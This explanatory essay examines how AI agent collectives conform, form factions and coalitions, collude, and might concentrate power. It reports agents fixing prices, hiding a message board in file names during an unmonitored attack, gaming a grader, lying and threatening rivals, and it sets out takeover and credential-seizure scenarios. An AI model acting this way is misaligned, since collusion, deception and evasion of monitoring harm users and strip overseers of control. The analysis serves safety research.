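A bias *h* of 0.2 in favour of an option has the same effect on the next agent as a 60–40 lead. If *β* is strong and *h* is weak, a group that starts with a large majority for the option it would normally reject can keep that majority. With a *β* of 2, for example, this can happen as long as *h* is below about 0.27. More than 60% of the pairs fell in this range for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. The paper calls such groups misaligned, meaning only that they hold the opposite of what they would have chosen from an even start.

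The researchers then added stubborn agents to groups of 50 ordinary ones and later removed them. In one test, Gemma agents that normally favoured gender self-identification over biological sex classification changed sides after 35 stubborn agents joined them, and did not change back when the 35 left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some pairs, a stubborn group of less than 10% was enough to cause a permanent change.

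Conformity also makes a group's settled position harder to change. For a group with no bias either way, the equations in the paper give a tipping point of about 10 stubborn agents per 50 ordinary ones when *β* is 2, and about 16 when *β* is 3. Only a new majority could move agents that always followed the majority. A minority has more influence before the group settles on a position, because a handful of stubborn agents can turn an even split into a small lead, which the others' conformity then enlarges.

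An agent reacts to the majority it sees, which may differ from the one that exists. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority can look bigger than it is by posting more than its share. Even a gatekeeper with no allies could show each agent a majority that doesn't exist.

### When one agent knows better

A choice between labels like k and z has no correct answer, but researchers have also tested agents on questions that do have one. Many of these studies borrow from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who found in the 1950s that people often repeat an obviously wrong answer if everyone before them has given it. The results for language models conflict. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by De Marzo's group in which models that made no mistakes on simple visual tasks began to give wrong answers when told that a group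 had done so. They gave in more often to "scientists" and "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots".

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), by contrast, models ignored a unanimous wrong majority when the prompt didn't name the experiment. Naming the Asch experiment made no difference to two Llama models but made gpt-oss-120B conform. That model may have been reproducing a famous result, so it is risky to read every such response as social influence. That explanation doesn't account for De Marzo's or Flint Ashery's results, because their prompts named no experiment.

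A collective faces a harder case when the majority's view is reasonable given what most agents know, and individual agents hold the facts that would correct it. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with groups of four agents choosing between two options in situations such as hiring someone or buying a property. The evidence all four agents shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents held further facts that, combined with the rest, showed the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model.

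Groups running on Mythos 5, the best performer, gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. Four agents voting by coin toss would give it a majority about 31% of the time, so discussion gave most of these groups little or no advantage over chance. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the groups' difficulty was in pooling their information rather than interpreting it.

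The group may fail because an agent never mentions its decisive fact, because it drops the fact once the others seem to agree, or because the others hear the fact but give it too little weight. The success rates alone are not enough to tell which of these causes is responsible. Anthropic compares this failure to findings that people in groups often spend their discussions on what everyone already knows.

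Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more would not solve the problem, because the dissenter might be lying. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle have caught the liar by looking for contradictions. As the rate of lying rose, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Unless an agent can check the reports it receives, making it more willing to listen to a minority with good evidence also makes it easier for a dishonest minority to steer.

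### From conformity to domination

Agents can agree on an arbitrary label without any of them ruling the others. In De Marzo's first experiment, every agent followed the same procedure, chance decided which label won, and no agent benefited from having started with it. Agreement also does not prove that the agents influenced each other, because copies of one model can make the same choice independently. When Anthropic simultaneously started 30 agents running the same model, 18 of them gave their working copy of a program the same name.

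Committed minorities are a more serious concern because they can decide what everyone else does. But changing a convention is different from ruling, and the game gave the winners no way to lock out challengers. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups, five committed agents could replace M with Q, and five others could presumably have changed it back. A minority would come closer to autocratic rule if it used conformity to establish a practice that protected its own position, such as accepting reports from one of its agents without checking them or letting that agent keep the administrator's password. It could then hold power through the reports and the password, even if the others stopped conforming.

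The experiments also do not show where a committed minority would come from. Researchers scripted the stubborn agents' behaviour, and the ordinary agents, which ran on the same kinds of model, gave way. An attacker could add stubborn agents on purpose, and a developer could add them by accident by writing a prompt that tells an agent always to use a certain tool or supplier. Such an agent is committed in the same sense, though it may have no aim beyond following its prompt.

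A minority's influence also has limits. The models in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's test moved towards words they already found plausible and almost never towards distant ones. 225 stubborn agents could not permanently change a group's view on energy. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could get round this limit by leading a model through a series of small, plausible steps, but their experiment did not test this. If this works, the distance between a group's first position and its last would be a poor guide to how hard the group is to manipulate.

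Real collectives differ from these experiments in ways that could help or hinder a minority. Each simulated group ran on a single model, and any agent could meet or observe any other. The agents mostly answered with a bare label and could not look anything up, and in the study of real opinions the researchers turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Agents that can run a test or consult a document have a reason to resist a mistaken majority, and a mixture of models might not share the same bias. But a minority in a real collective could also exploit a title, a good reputation or control over what the rest can read, none of which any agent in the simulated groups had.

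The simulated groups also had no competing interests. De Marzo told Dolan that adding goals or rewards would probably make agreement easier. That seems likely if all the agents want the same thing, but agents that stand to lose from the majority's choice have a reason to resist it, and perhaps to work together.

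## How agents form factions and what holds a coalition together

Members of a faction share an aim, whereas agents can end up on the same side through conformity alone. *The Federalist 10* (James Madison, 1787), an essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution, defines a faction as a number of citizens "united and actuated by some common impulse of passion, or of interest" that runs against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community.

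AI agents can meet Madison's definition of a faction without having feelings. A prompt to maximise a score gives an agent an interest, because its choices then depend on what raises the score. The agents must also share this interest, so that a gain for one counts as a gain for the others, and it must conflict with what the rest of the collective needs. Madison did not require a secret agreement, so he would presumably have called ten copies of a model a faction if they voted alike at the others' expense, even if they had never exchanged a message. A faction in the narrower sense of a coalition must also coordinate and persist.

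Madison considered curing faction by giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests, but dismissed this as impracticable. A developer can come closer to it by running copies of one model, but copies with different tasks still have different interests. The three agents that Anthropic told to translate one program into different languages ran on the same model and still fought over the server. Madison thought the most common and durable source of faction was unequal property. The nearest equivalent among agents is an unequal share of computing time, money or access rights, which can arise as easily among copies of one model as among different models.

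### How a minority can win a majority vote

Madison worried less about minority factions than about majority ones. He expected the majority to outvote a minority faction, so the faction might disrupt the government but could not rule through it. Private agreements can get around this protection.

Suppose nine agents decide by majority, and five of them agree to settle each question among themselves first and then vote as a bloc. The bloc's five votes always win, and three of its members are enough to decide how it votes, so three agents can decide for all nine. If those three make a pact to vote together inside the bloc, any two of them can pass a proposal that the other seven agents oppose. It wins by two to one in the pact, by three to two in the bloc and by five to four in the full vote. Three of the seven opponents vote for it in the full vote because they agreed to follow the bloc.

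If a bare majority of agents agrees to vote as a bloc, a bare majority within that bloc can make the same pact and control the bloc's vote. Among 1,001 agents, nine such pacts, each inside the previous one, would let two agents decide for the whole collective. A larger collective would need more pacts, but two agents could still decide.

Agents have a reason to join such a bloc. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated the chance that one member's vote decides the result when everyone votes by tossing a coin. Felsenthal and Machover (2006), in *Further reflections on the expediency and stability of alliances*, used the same measure to work out which blocs would last. For nine voters, the numbers are:

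| Size of the bloc | Chance that a member's vote is decisive | Chance for an outsider | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 27.3% | – | – |
| 3 | 39.1% | 15.6% | Outsiders form a rival bloc |
| 4 | 35.2% | 6.3% | Outsiders form a rival bloc |
| 5 | 37.5% | 0 | Stable |
| 6 or 7 | 31.3% | 0 | Five members eject the others |
| 8 | 27.3% | 0 | No gain from joining |

Gelman was mainly interested in what happens when everyone forms blocs. If three of nine voters form a bloc, the other six can form two more blocs of three. Each voter then has a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote, which is lower than if nobody had formed a bloc. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. Gelman expected blocs to keep forming and dissolving as voters sought small gains in power.

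Felsenthal and Machover disagreed in one case, arguing that a bloc just larger than half the group can last because its members have nothing better to move to and the outsiders' votes can't change the result. They also considered the inner pact of three, which would raise its members' chance from 37.5% to 50%. But the two members left out would then dissolve the bloc and might build a new one with three of the four outsiders, so members that foresee this will not make the pact.

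The scheme that lets two agents rule nine therefore works only if the losing members don't notice the pact or can't leave the bloc. In an AI collective, three members of a five-agent bloc may share a channel that the other two can't read, and an agent's prompt may require it to follow the bloc's decision whatever happens inside the bloc.

### Why coalitions break up

Felsenthal and Machover assumed that all members of a bloc have an equal say. If votes within a bloc can be unequal, even the bloc of five can be broken up. The four outsiders can offer one of its members a place in a new bloc where that member has three votes, each outsider has one, and a decision requires four. The defector's chance of being decisive would rise from 37.5% to 87.5%, and each outsider's from zero to 12.5%, so all five would gain.

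When three agents decide by majority vote how to divide something that can be split into any amounts, the agent left out can always make one of the others a better offer. For example, suppose agents A, B and C are dividing 100 units of computing time, and each seeks as much as possible for itself. A and B agree to take 50 each. C has nothing, so it offers B 60 units and keeps 40. Now A has nothing, and it can win C over by offering 50.

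No division escapes this problem. For a division to be safe, every pair of agents must already have at least 100 units between them, or that pair could vote itself more:

*a* + *b* ≥ 100

*b* + *c* ≥ 100

*a* + *c* ≥ 100

Adding the three inequalities gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 300, so the agents would need at least 150 units, but they have only 100. Game theorists call the set of safe divisions the core, and here the core is empty.

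Giving A a veto would end the bidding, because B and C could then only compete to be A's partner, and each would have a reason to accept less than the other. The only division that no pair could improve on would give A all 100 units. Coalitions may therefore shift less in collectives where one agent has a veto, because that agent can take nearly everything.

Agents may stop bargaining even when the core is empty, because they run out of time or tokens. B might also refuse C's 60 units, since A could then win C over and leave B with nothing. The calculation shows that no coalition is safe from a better offer, but not which coalition will form or how long it will last.

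### What could hold a coalition together

C's offer tempts B only because B's own units are all that count toward its goal. If A and B are working on the same task for the same user, 60 units for B are worse than 100 for the pair, and C cannot outbid A. A shared goal is probably the strongest bond between agents, and developers routinely create it by giving several agents one assignment. A shared goal becomes dangerous to the rest of a collective when those agents share resources with others that have different assignments, as when several firms' agents use one market or one computing cluster.

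Running on the same model is a weaker bond. An agent can guess what a copy will do by considering what it would do itself, but agents that can predict each other don't necessarily help each other. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

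Enforceable commitments could also protect the agreement between A and B. People rely on contracts and courts, which agents mostly lack. A and B could instead hand their votes to a program that neither can change alone, so B could not accept C's offer. The agreement's security would then depend on who has access rights to the program, since an agent with administrator rights could rewrite the program.

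Agents sometimes keep a promise that nothing enforces. When a speed contest settled the server dispute, the losers kept to the result even though this meant abandoning their users' instructions. Anthropic calls the contest a commitment device. But it settled a conflict among all the agents present. An agreement between two agents against a third might be harder to keep, because the third has a strong incentive to persuade one of them to break it.

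### Repeated dealings and price-fixing

An agent that expects to meet the same partners again has more to lose by cheating them. The effect is easy to calculate for sellers of an identical product. Suppose *n* sellers agree on a high price and share the profit equally. A seller that undercuts the others slightly gets the whole profit for one round, after which a price war leaves nobody with any. If *δ* is the probability that there will be another round, an honest seller can expect 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds in total and gets 1/*n* of the profit in each. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when:

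*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

To sustain their agreement, three sellers need at least a 67% chance of another round, and eight need at least 87.5%. Larger groups need a higher chance because each seller who keeps to the agreement gets a smaller share, while the reward for cheating stays the same. The sellers must also be able to see who cheated and remember it. Agents that start every task with an empty memory cannot punish cheating in earlier tasks.

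Anthropic's simulated market had most of these conditions. Each of the three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price of 10 and was supposed to maximise its own profit. In the first round, one agent used the private channel to warn that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

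Anthropic regards the second result as collusion too, but matching prices alone would not prove it. Competing sellers with equal costs should also arrive at the same price, close to 10, whereas collusion would keep it well above that. Anthropic does not report the prices in the version without messages or how many runs ended this way. Copies of one model might also choose the same price because they reason alike. The cause would hardly matter to buyers if the price was high, but an operator trying to prevent such prices would have to do more than close a private channel.

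The version with messages is better evidence of deliberate coordination, because the agents stated their agreement in words. It also bears on Madison's argument that large groups are safer because people with dishonest purposes distrust each other, which hinders them more as they need more accomplices. Anthropic's agents proposed price-fixing almost at once and had an agreement by the third round. But there were only eight sellers, and the group included no outsider who might expose the plan or bid for a member's support.

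Madison's other reason for preferring a large republic was that it would contain more varied interests, so a majority would seldom want the same thing. Adding copies of one model with one goal makes a collective larger without adding that variety.

### Familiar partners

Agents may also form groups without bargaining over anything. In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) ran a "cocktail party" for ten agents on Claude 2.1, now a very old model. The agents had no assigned roles, relationships or goals. In each of 30 rounds, they sent invitations to chat, accepted or declined the ones they received, and talked in pairs until one left.

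The agents in Lai and colleagues' study gradually kept to familiar partners. The ratio of different partners to conversations for each agent, measured over a moving window of ten rounds, fell by about 0.006 per round. The same ratio for invitations fell by 0.010. The topics of pairs that had talked more than five times also drifted away from the group's average, while those of less familiar pairs moved closer to it. The same pattern appeared with Claude 3 Opus.

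This shows that agents can form stable circles without being assigned to them, and such circles might make later coordination easier. But the agents had nothing to win from each other and no one to exclude. A preference for continuing an earlier conversation could explain the narrowing.

In a further test, the agents did not favour their friends. Two agents at a time received $100 each and could put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenters increased by 30% and divided equally. An agent got back only 65 cents of each dollar it contributed, so a selfish agent would keep its money. Agents from the party contributed more than agents with no history, who gave $72.50 on average. But two agents that had talked often gave about $88 each, while two that had never met gave $97 each. This compares only one pair of each kind, and Lai and colleagues suggest that differences between the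 individual agents may explain the gap. Still, the result gives no sign that the circles had become factions.

### "Tribes" competing for a scarce resource

Two studies from George Washington University report what they call tribes among AI agents. Both use a game in which each agent decides each round whether to request one unit of a limited resource, such as a charging slot. If the requests stay within capacity, agents that requested a unit gain a point and the others lose a point. If the requests exceed capacity, the system overloads and the scoring is reversed.

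In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used seven agents running on small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. He varied the resource's capacity from one unit to six and ran 500 rounds with 20 random starts for each setting. The agents never exchanged messages. Each model received a string of digits showing how many agents had made requests in recent rounds, and predicted the next digit. Separate code used that prediction and the agent's disposition, a number between 0 and 1, to set the probability that the agent would request the resource. An agent at 1 followed its model's forecast and an agent at 0 did the opposite. Dispositions could change with experience.

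In the most elaborate version, Johnson added code that sorted the agents into tribes. Agents built up loyalty to a tribe according to how well the tribe was doing, and when an agent's loyalty fell too low, the code moved that agent to the tribe whose disposition was closest to its own. With a capacity of two, the agents typically split into two opposing tribes of three, plus one loner, within about 50 rounds.

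The tribes are therefore part of the experiment's design. The language models predicted digits and did not choose allies, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form similar groups through interaction alone. He defends using small models by arguing that cars and medical devices will run models of about this size offline. That is a reasonable defence of the study as a test of overload, but it does not show that tribes would form spontaneously.

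The tribes sometimes helped the collective. When the resource was scarce, the grouping rule made overload less frequent, by 11.9 percentage points in one comparison. Johnson attributes this to smaller swings in demand. If all seven agents act as one, demand jumps between zero and seven. The variance of demand grows with the sum of the squares of the group sizes, which is 49 for a single group of seven but only 19 for groups of three, three and one. When the resource was plentiful, the tribes made overload more frequent, by 8.9 percentage points in collectives of 15 agents with a capacity of 10.

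In Johnson's scarcest setting, seven agents competed for one unit of the resource. The system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents in tribes that followed their models' forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Johnson describes this as tribal dominance that benefits individuals while the collective fails. The scoring rule suggests a less dramatic reading, because agents win an overloaded round by staying away. These agents must therefore have won by holding back in at least three quarters of all rounds. They were good at predicting a crowd but did not capture the resource. Agents that followed forecasts also won often in the version without tribes.

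*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) ran a similar game 43 times with larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each run had three or four agents and lasted 30 to 100 rounds. These agents knew the capacity and the number of players but could not communicate. With four agents and two units, the larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Four agents tossing coins would overload it 31.25% of the time.

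These figures are a serious warning about letting language models share a resource without coordination. They are weaker evidence that more capable models do worse because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts assigned and in how the experimenters added randomness. All of the models are at least a generation old.

The tribes in this study are statistical categories. Mori and Johnson pooled 154 agents from all the runs, described each by measures such as how often it requested the resource, and had a clustering program divide them into three types:

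| Type | Share of agents | Average rate of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% |

Two agents of the same type may never have played in the same game. The prompts also explain much of how agents were sorted into types. Agents told they were optimists became Opportunistic 73% of the time, and agents told to be cautious became Conservative 58% of the time.

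A faction's members would have to act in concert, but the agents barely did in the runs where Mori and Johnson checked this. They gave three agents the same personality and used the correlations between their choices to calculate how many independent agents the group was equivalent to. The result was between 2.88 and 2.98 for every personality tested, where three would mean no correlation. A group of three optimists still overloaded a single unit in 89% of rounds, but three agents that each independently requested it 80% of the time would overload it at nearly the same rate.

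Clusters in who talks to whom or in how agents behave are therefore not enough to establish that a faction exists. Investigators would also need to show that the members coordinate, treat outsiders differently, and gain at the outsiders' expense over many rounds. Agents may need to communicate to form factions. Mori and Johnson describe earlier work by Takata and colleagues in which 20 agents that could talk to each other formed social groups in a version of this game, though forming groups does not by itself show that they exploited outsiders.

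An experiment with people offers a more direct test. *Group Identity and Coalition Formation* sorted participants by their taste in paintings, then had them divide money in trios by majority vote. Some trios came from a single group, while others had two members from one group and one from the other. Researchers could run the same game with two copies of one model and an agent built on another, and let the outsider offer one copy a better deal than its fellow copy does. If the copies kept refusing better offers to stay together, and did so less when paired with unrelated agents, that would be good evidence of a bond that could support a faction.

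## The argument that an advantage can grow into autocratic rule

An agent or faction that is ahead of the rest does not yet rule them. The argument that a lead can grow into autocratic rule has five premises:

1. Agents differ in capability or position.
2. An advantage brings further advantage.
3. The leader can exclude its rivals.
4. The other agents fail to combine against it.
5. Reversing its lead becomes harder with time.

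The first premise is the easiest to grant, because models differ in ability and even copies of one model can differ in position. These differences may not last, because rivals adapt. Hammond and colleagues describe how agents that exploit each other's weaknesses force each other to overcome them, an effect that developers used to train the Go program AlphaGo. But even a small initial difference is enough for the argument if it grows before the others catch up.

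### How a small lead can run away

Runaway concentration is a process in which having more power makes it easier to gain still more. A simple model makes this exact. Two agents share all the influence in a collective, and *r* is the leader's influence divided by the other agent's. Each round raises *r* to a fixed power *k*, the growth exponent:

*r*(*t*+1) = *r*(*t*)^*k*

If the agents start with 55% and 45%, *r* is about 1.22, and the leader's share changes as follows:

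| Growth exponent | Start | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 51.3% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1.1 | 55% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 61.1% | 73.4% | 90.8% |

Each round multiplies the logarithm of *r* by *k*, so any lead grows if *k* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The size of the initial lead affects only how long this takes. With *k* at 1.5, a leader that starts with 51% reaches 91% after ten rounds instead of six.

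An exponent barely above 1 is harder to notice. At 1.1, the leader needs 26 rounds to reach 91%, and its share rises by less than four points in the first six. *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* (2008) makes a similar point about large networks. A network with an exponent slightly above 1 can look for a very long time like one with an exponent of exactly 1.

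In a group of ten, a leader that starts with 1.22 times the influence of each other member has 12% of the total. With an exponent of 1.5, its share rises to 34% after five rounds and 52% after six, when the other nine can no longer outweigh it together.

This model reallocates all influence in every round, which is faster than most real processes. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) studies a slower version, in which balls are added to bins one at a time. The chance that a bin gets the next ball is proportional to the number it already has, raised to a power. Agents competing for tasks are in a similar position. If one of two agents has done 55 of the first 100 tasks and the exponent is 1.5, it has a 57.5% chance of getting the next one, so its share tends to rise. If the exponent is 0.5, its chance is 52.5%, so its share tends to fall.

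With an exponent above 1, one bin eventually receives every new ball. Luck can decide which bin that is while there are few balls, but once there are many, a bin with more than half of them will most likely keep its lead. In a growing network, the equivalent is a single node linked to almost every other, according to *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, and in an AI collective that node would be a hub.

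Even at an exponent of 0.5, the leader is more likely than its rival to get the next task, but its advantage can still shrink. The advantage keeps growing only if the leader's share of whatever comes next is larger than the share it already has.

### What sets the growth exponent

In a working collective, the exponent depends largely on rules that designers choose. If a router always sends tasks to the agent with the best record, an agent with even a narrow lead gets all of the work. If the agents are equally good, dividing tasks in proportion to past successes gives an exponent of about 1, and reserving some tasks for little-used agents lowers it. A reputation system that keeps a running total favours whichever agent started first, while one that averages over recent tasks lets a newcomer catch up.

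Computing budgets have diminishing returns, which are a common reason to doubt that leads keep growing. Suppose an agent's output is proportional to its budget raised to the power *a*, and the operator sets the next budgets in proportion to output raised to the power *b*. The ratio between two agents' budgets then goes from *r* to *r*^(*ab*), so *k* = *ab*.

If an agent needs four times the budget to double its output, *a* is 0.5. If the operator sets budgets in proportion to output, *b* is 1, so the growth exponent is 0.5 and leads fade. If the operator rewards the best performers steeply, with a *b* of 3, the exponent is 1.5 and leads grow. Diminishing returns therefore don't prevent a runaway lead if the rewards for success are steep enough.

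Agents added to a leader's side may not achieve more together than they would separately, either. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that Anthropic's agents found about as many security flaws per token working as a coordinated group as working separately. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where attackers gain from acting before the defenders respond.

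Access rights can matter more than any of these rules, because they may let an agent rewrite the rules. An agent that can edit the router, the scores or the budgets can raise the exponent for its own benefit, even if the designers set it below 1.

### Whether advantages grow among AI agents

Preferential attachment is the tendency of well-connected members of a network to attract new connections. Hammond and colleagues warn that it could give AI systems a more central role than anyone intended and distribute power unequally. Part of their concern is that AI systems may prefer dealing with other AI systems to dealing with people, for example because AI systems respond faster or cost less.

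In the standard mathematical version of preferential attachment, a member's chance of a new connection is proportional to the number it already has, which means an exponent of 1. *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (Kunegis, Blattner and Moser, 2013) measured the exponent in 47 networks, including friendships, messages and edits to Wikipedia. It was above 1 in some types of network and below 1 in others. Hammond and colleagues cite this work to show that preferential attachment can have large effects, but it doesn't show that a typical network develops a runaway concentration of connections.

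There is also a theoretical reason to expect low exponents. *Sublinear but Never Superlinear Preferential Attachment by Local Network Growth* (2012) considers networks in which a newcomer reaches one member and may follow a link from there to another. This favors popular members, but the exponent never exceeds 1.

But agents often see more than their own neighbourhood. A directory or leaderboard shows them who is popular across the whole collective, and language models can react strongly to such information. In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash chose connections for a growing network. The resulting network looked much more like one in which newcomers always pick the most connected member than like one grown by ordinary preferential attachment. But the model was given only the number of links each member had, so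 it could not have preferred a better but less popular member.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let agents judge quality for themselves. Agents on 13 models took turns choosing among 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups of 720 agents also saw how many recommendations each song had so far. In those groups, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that saw no counts did. This was true for 12 of the 13 models, and for all 13 when the software also sorted the titles by popularity.

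This experiment used songs, but a directory that ranks agents by past jobs could help an early leader in the same way. The main reason to doubt this is that the effect was weaker in more capable models. When the titles were sorted, GPT-5 herded about as much as people did in a comparable experiment, so today's best models may herd less than most of those tested.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy give a reason to think that growth can stop. They proved that the prominence of each type of agent in their model converges to a single stable level, so an early lead would not decide the outcome. This does not rule out runaway growth by an individual agent, because an agent's own popularity gave it no edge over others of its type. Their software chose a type according to its prominence and then picked an agent of that type at random.

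### Why a leader might seek control

An agent can win most of a collective's work without trying to control anyone. Anderson gives three reasons why groups of agents that coordinate without permission may develop more ambitious goals than their members started with. The core of the argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how swarms of agents could indirectly raise the risk of an AI takeover.

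- **Formation:** An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit or coerce others.
- **Drift:** If agents in a group occasionally acquire new goals, the ambitious ones make their holders seek influence and are therefore the likeliest to spread.
- **Selection:** When operators or accidents break up such groups, the most covert and persistent ones survive, and Anderson expects these to be more ambitious.

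Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had made a similar argument about drift in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. The post argues that an AI system which values long-term influence has a motive to pass that value on to later instances, for example through a shared memory, but it calls the risk speculative. A later Redwood Research post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky" for the same reason. It still considers current systems quite unlikely to become consistently misaligned this way, because they are not reliable or stealthy enough and plan poorly over long periods.

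Anderson's main evidence is an incident that OpenAI researchers described in August 2026. Agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used file names as a hidden message board. They seem to have sought out other agents mainly after getting stuck, which fits the argument about formation. OpenAI unknowingly cleared the board, and the agents eventually rebuilt it, which is consistent with the argument about selection.

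The incident doesn't support the argument about drift, because the group kept to the unambitious goal of getting the answers to its test. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the test, so it doesn't show how long such a group would survive under normal supervision.

Behaviour can spread quickly among agents. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a Google DeepMind report on 100 agents that shared a set of 71 open problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the trick had spread through a shared library and the grader had marked the other 34 as solved. Some agents were reluctant to use the trick at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

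Agents have an obvious reason to adopt a trick that raises their score, whereas an ambitious goal could distract them from the task they are scored on. Anderson says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily than modest ones, after accounting for how often agents try to spread them. Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to prevent.

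Developers can also unintentionally select for a drive to dominate. Hammond and colleagues point out that if developers judge agents by their performance relative to one another, one agent's loss becomes another's gain, which could favour aggression and deceit. Anderson describes how Claude, after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents, lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to training on business tasks, and it disappeared in a later model trained without either.

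Selection need not favour conflict in every model. Hammond and colleagues also report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which each generation of agents could inherit successful strategies from the last. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and fell. The models are old, but the difference suggests that the same competitive setting can reward different behaviour in different models.

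### Whether the leader can exclude its rivals

Exclusion among software agents can be quick and complete, as the lockouts in Anthropic's server dispute showed. A leader can also exclude rivals without meaning to. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, an agent could not recommend a song it had not picked from the list, however good the lyrics were. Similarly, an agent that receives no tasks cannot show that it has improved.

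The operator controls much of this, since it can keep agents on separate machines and start a new rival to the leader at any time. This protection fails if the leader obtains the operator's credentials, or if the operator sees no reason to intervene because the leader's results look good.

A leader that excludes its rivals may also lose what they contribute. If it raises its share of the collective's output from 55% to 91%, it gains only if total output falls by less than about 39%. A leader that depends on many specialists could easily lose more than that. But the loss may come long after the gain, for example when a problem turns up that only an excluded agent could have solved.

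*AGI & War*, an essay about a possible conflict between people and superintelligent AI, gives a reason why this disadvantage might shrink. It argues that powerful people find trade with weaker ones worthwhile today because human work accounts for most of the value of production. By the same reasoning, a leading agent that could run copies of itself would lose little by excluding others that do the same work. It would lose more by excluding agents with different abilities or information, since copies cannot supply those. Whether the leading agent would benefit from ruling a collective therefore depends partly on how much the collective gains from variety.

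### Whether the others can stop it in time

Agents that would all gain from stopping a leader may still fail to do so. Each has a reason to wait for someone else, because the first to resist bears the risk while all of them share the benefit. The leader can also win over a few of them with a better deal, since alliances against a leader are unstable, like other coalitions.

Training may also make agents more likely to defer. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to other agents in the Hugging Face attack. So far, there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. But agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it were not a representative sample of the agents that might have resisted.

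The leader's allies may desert it for a better offer, and agents working for the same user have a common interest in defending the task. But the other agents must also act early enough to stop the leader. In the example of ten agents, an alliance of the other nine could outweigh the leader after five rounds but not after six. Agents that cannot see how influence is distributed may act too late.

The fifth premise, that reversal becomes harder with time, looks strong in the two-agent model. At the start, taking five percentage points from the leader restores equality, but after six rounds at an exponent of 1.5, it takes 41 points. People in the original song experiment gradually corrected some of their early choices, but language models in Hashemi and colleagues' version were less able to do so.

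Speed can also leave operators little time to respond. Price and colleagues write that public vote counts and trending feeds on Moltbook could let agents build in days an advantage that would otherwise take months. Hammond and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading contributed to the fall, and regulators and exchanges could respond only by pausing trading.

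But the growth rule can be easier to change than the shares. If an operator lowers the exponent from 1.5 to 0.5 after the sixth round, the leader's share falls from 91% to 76%, 64% and then 57% over the next three rounds, which undoes most of what it gained in the first six. Activity also doesn't turn into authority just because time passes, since Li and colleagues found no lasting elite on Moltbook. A leader becomes hard to dislodge when it controls the growth rule and can stop anyone from lowering the exponent.

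### Law, trade and compromise

Matthew Barnett has argued that unequal agents with different values will usually do better by trading than by fighting. Barnett writes mainly about AI and people, but the reasoning also applies between AI agents. People constantly deal with strangers whose values they don't share, as when they buy a meal in a restaurant. A very capable agent could become rich by selling its work. Trying to seize power would be riskier, because the attempt might fail and bring punishment, and every additional ally makes it more likely that someone will expose the plan.

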